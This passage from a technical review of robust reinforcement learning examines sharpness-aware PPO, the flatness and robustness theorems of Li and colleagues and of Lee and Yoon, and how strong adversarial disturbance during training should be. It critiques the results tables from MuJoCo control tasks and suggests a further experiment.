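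### Sharp and flat peaks

Peaks also differ in how quickly the return falls when the weights change. Li and colleagues measure this sharpness by $\|H_\theta\|^2$, the sum of the squared second derivatives of the return with respect to the weights. For standard training they derive a limit $\|H_\theta\|^2\le C$, where $C$ depends on the batch size $B$, the step size and the noise in the slope estimates. Their theorem for full adversarial training can be rearranged as

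$$\|H_\theta\|^2\le C\,\frac{x}{1-x},\qquad x=\frac{\epsilon^2 c\,\|H_\nu\|^2}{B},$$

where $H_\nu$ contains the second derivatives with respect to the disturbance and $c$ is another noise constant. At $x=0.5$ the limit equals the one for standard training. At $x=0.1$ it is nine times lower, and at $x=0.9$ nine times higher. Li and colleagues conclude that sufficiently robust training can keep the agent's ability to generalise and may improve it.

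The theorem is weak support for higher clean returns. It compares upper limits on sharpness, and a flat peak can still have a low return. It also treats the return near the peak as a simple quadratic in which weights and disturbances do not interact, and assumes that training stays near the peak and that noise grows with sharpness. Its step-size condition is especially hard to accept, because training normally needs smaller steps to settle on a peak. The condition requires steps so large that, without noise, each one would end at least as far from the peak as it began.

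### Sharpness-aware PPO

Lee and Yoon (2025), in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, searched for flat peaks directly. They combined PPO with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method from supervised learning that seeks weights whose neighbours also perform well. PPO collects clean experience and computes the slope $g$ of its loss as usual. SAM then moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that makes the loss worse, computes the slope there, and applies that slope to the original weights:

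$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,\nabla L\Big(\theta+\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Each update needs two slope calculations. SAM disturbs neither the observations nor the actions.

In Lee and Yoon's illustration, an agent must reach a goal on a plane with a very narrow passage between two obstacles. An agent trained with standard PPO takes the shortest route, close to the obstacles, where a slight error in movement can cause a collision. The agent trained with SAM keeps a safer distance. In a task that rewards speed, this detour would lower clean reward if the agent always moved exactly as intended.

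Lee and Yoon also offer a proof that flatness makes a policy robust to changed actions. They call a peak $E$-flat if the return stays the same for every weight change of length up to $E$. A policy is $\Delta$-action robust if its return stays the same for every change in its actions of size up to $\Delta$. Their proposition is

$$\Delta\le\|J\|E+O(E^2),$$

where $J$ describes how the average action responds to the weights. The idea is that a small weight change shifts the average action by about $J$ times that change. If the return survives the weight change, it must survive the resulting shift in actions.

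However, the inequality only sets an upper limit on $\Delta$. If $\|J\|=2$ and $E=0.1$, $\Delta$ could be about 0.2, but it could also be 0.001, so the inequality guarantees no particular amount of robustness. The proof covers only shifts in action that some small weight change can produce. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restates the result with an explicit assumption that, in any one state, small weight changes can shift the action in every direction. But a single weight change affects the actions in all states together, while an attacker could choose a different shift at every step.

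### Flat in the weights or smooth in the observations

A flat peak is not the same as a smooth policy. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes adversarial training and SAM as parallel methods, the first applied to a network's inputs and the second to its weights. For example, suppose an agent's action is $w\times s$, where $w$ is its only weight and $s$ is its only sensor reading. If $w=10$ and $s=0.01$, changing the weight by 0.1 moves the action by only 0.001, but changing the reading by 0.1 moves it by 1. If $w=0.01$ and $s=10$, the two effects are reversed.

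Distance between weights is also an imperfect measure of how much two policies differ, because very different weights can produce the same behaviour. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) therefore optimizes for high reward across all policies with similar output probabilities. *SHAPO* (2026), a sharpness-aware method for safe exploration, also adapts the idea to policies and presents it as caution about an uncertain policy.

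Lee and Yoon trained agents with five random seeds and ran 100 test episodes per evaluation. The table shows clean returns averaged across their tests of action noise, body mass and friction. Peak curvature is the largest second derivative in any direction, so lower values mean a flatter peak.

| Task | PPO | PPO with SAM | Change in return | PPO curvature | Curvature with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
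| HalfCheetah | 4,773 | 6,549 | +37% | 15,193 | 276 |
| Hopper | 3,169 | 3,588 | +13% | 131 | 81 |
| Walker2d | 4,945 | 5,136 | +4% | 7,240 | 272 |

SAM raised clean return in HalfCheetah, where SA-PPO and training with randomized smoothing both lowered it. SAM therefore seems to help in a way that smoothness does not. But the size of its gains does not match the size of the reductions in curvature. Curvature fell 27-fold in Walker2d, where return rose 4 per cent, and by less than half in Hopper, where return rose 13 per cent.

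The tables give no error bars, and some scores vary a lot between tests. Agents trained with Pinto and colleagues' pushing opponent scored 4,996 in HalfCheetah without disturbance in one test and 6,561 in another. The standard agent used for comparison was also not especially strong. Zhang and colleagues' standard HalfCheetah agent scored 7,117 in 2021, more than the SAM agents.

Lee and Yoon report similar gains from adding SAM to TRPO. However, the mass and friction results for standard TRPO match those for PPO to the last digit, so one set is probably a copying error. The action-noise results are not duplicated, and in those tests SAM raised TRPO's clean return by 15 per cent in HalfCheetah, 14 per cent in Hopper and 2 per cent in Walker2d. In two simple tasks with discrete actions, PPO scored the same with and without SAM.

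### Mild and strong disturbances

Mild disturbance might help the search for a good policy by smoothing the relationship between the policy's weights and its return. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) showed that the return can vary so irregularly with the weights that no direction reliably improves it. According to *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024), randomness in the agent's actions smooths these irregularities but also changes the objective, which suggests that an intermediate amount works best. Disturbed observations might have a similar effect. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) found that adversarial training of a model that predicts the results of actions made the planning objective smoother, but the planning searched over sequences of actions rather than a policy's weights.

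Li and colleagues' tests of the weight $\kappa$ come closest to varying the strength of robust training while keeping the method the same. The table shows clean returns.

| Weight on the disturbed part | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard PPO) | 3,081 | 4,662 | 5,048 | 5,381 |
| 0.1 | 2,151 | 4,672 | 5,133 | 5,596 |
| 0.3 | 3,684 | 4,732 | 4,837 | 5,557 |
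| 1.0 | 3,636 | 4,401 | 3,843 | 5,024 |
| Disturbed part only | 3,675 | 4,287 | 3,619 | 3,647 |

In Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, agents trained with a small weight have slightly higher returns than standard PPO, and those trained with large weights have clearly lower returns. The gains are less convincing than the losses, because they are only 2 to 4 per cent and, in HalfCheetah and Ant, about one standard error over 50 episodes. Hopper does not follow this pattern, since its return is lowest at the smallest weight.

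The results in Humanoid give the strongest support for a helpful effect. BARPO scored 6,177 even without the ordinary objective, compared with 5,227 for standard PPO and 551 for full adversarial training. BARPO and full adversarial training differ in what the attacker looks for, so the choice of attacker decided whether training worked. SAM is also sensitive to its strength, set by $\rho$. In Hopper, Lee and Yoon got the best results with $\rho=0.01$, while training became unstable and performance fell sharply at 0.05 and 0.1.

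For this reason, some researchers introduce the attacker gradually. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) starts with an attacker that chooses partly at random and strengthens it during training. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) trained a PPO policy to steer four agents across small grids. When the attacks targeted the policy as it learned, it soon became almost deterministic. PPO needs some variety in its actions to discover better ones, so a strong attacker can also block the search this way.

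Ahmed instead computed the attacks against a fixed copy of an earlier policy, and applied a smoothness penalty only after the agents had begun to learn the task. The share of agents reaching their goals rose from 95.8 to 96.7 per cent without attack, and from 2.5 to 59.2 per cent under the most damaging attack. Performance without attack had little room to improve, so the result shows that robust training can protect agents with little loss of that performance, but not that it helps the search for a good policy.

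Q-learning may be less prone to these traps. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, attacked agents while they collected experience but updated their value estimates from the true states with the ordinary Bellman target. With a discount factor below 1 and a table of values, the estimates converge to the ordinary $Q^*$ if the agent tries every action in every state often enough. The attack changes which states the agent visits but not the values it converges to. In experiments on two grid tasks and a pole-balancing task, these agents performed about as well as standard Q-learning agents under attack.

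A direct test for PPO would be to continue training a robust agent with only the ordinary objective, and to train a standard agent for the same number of extra steps. If robust training had led the search to a better region of policy space, the robust agent should keep its higher clean return even as its robustness fades.
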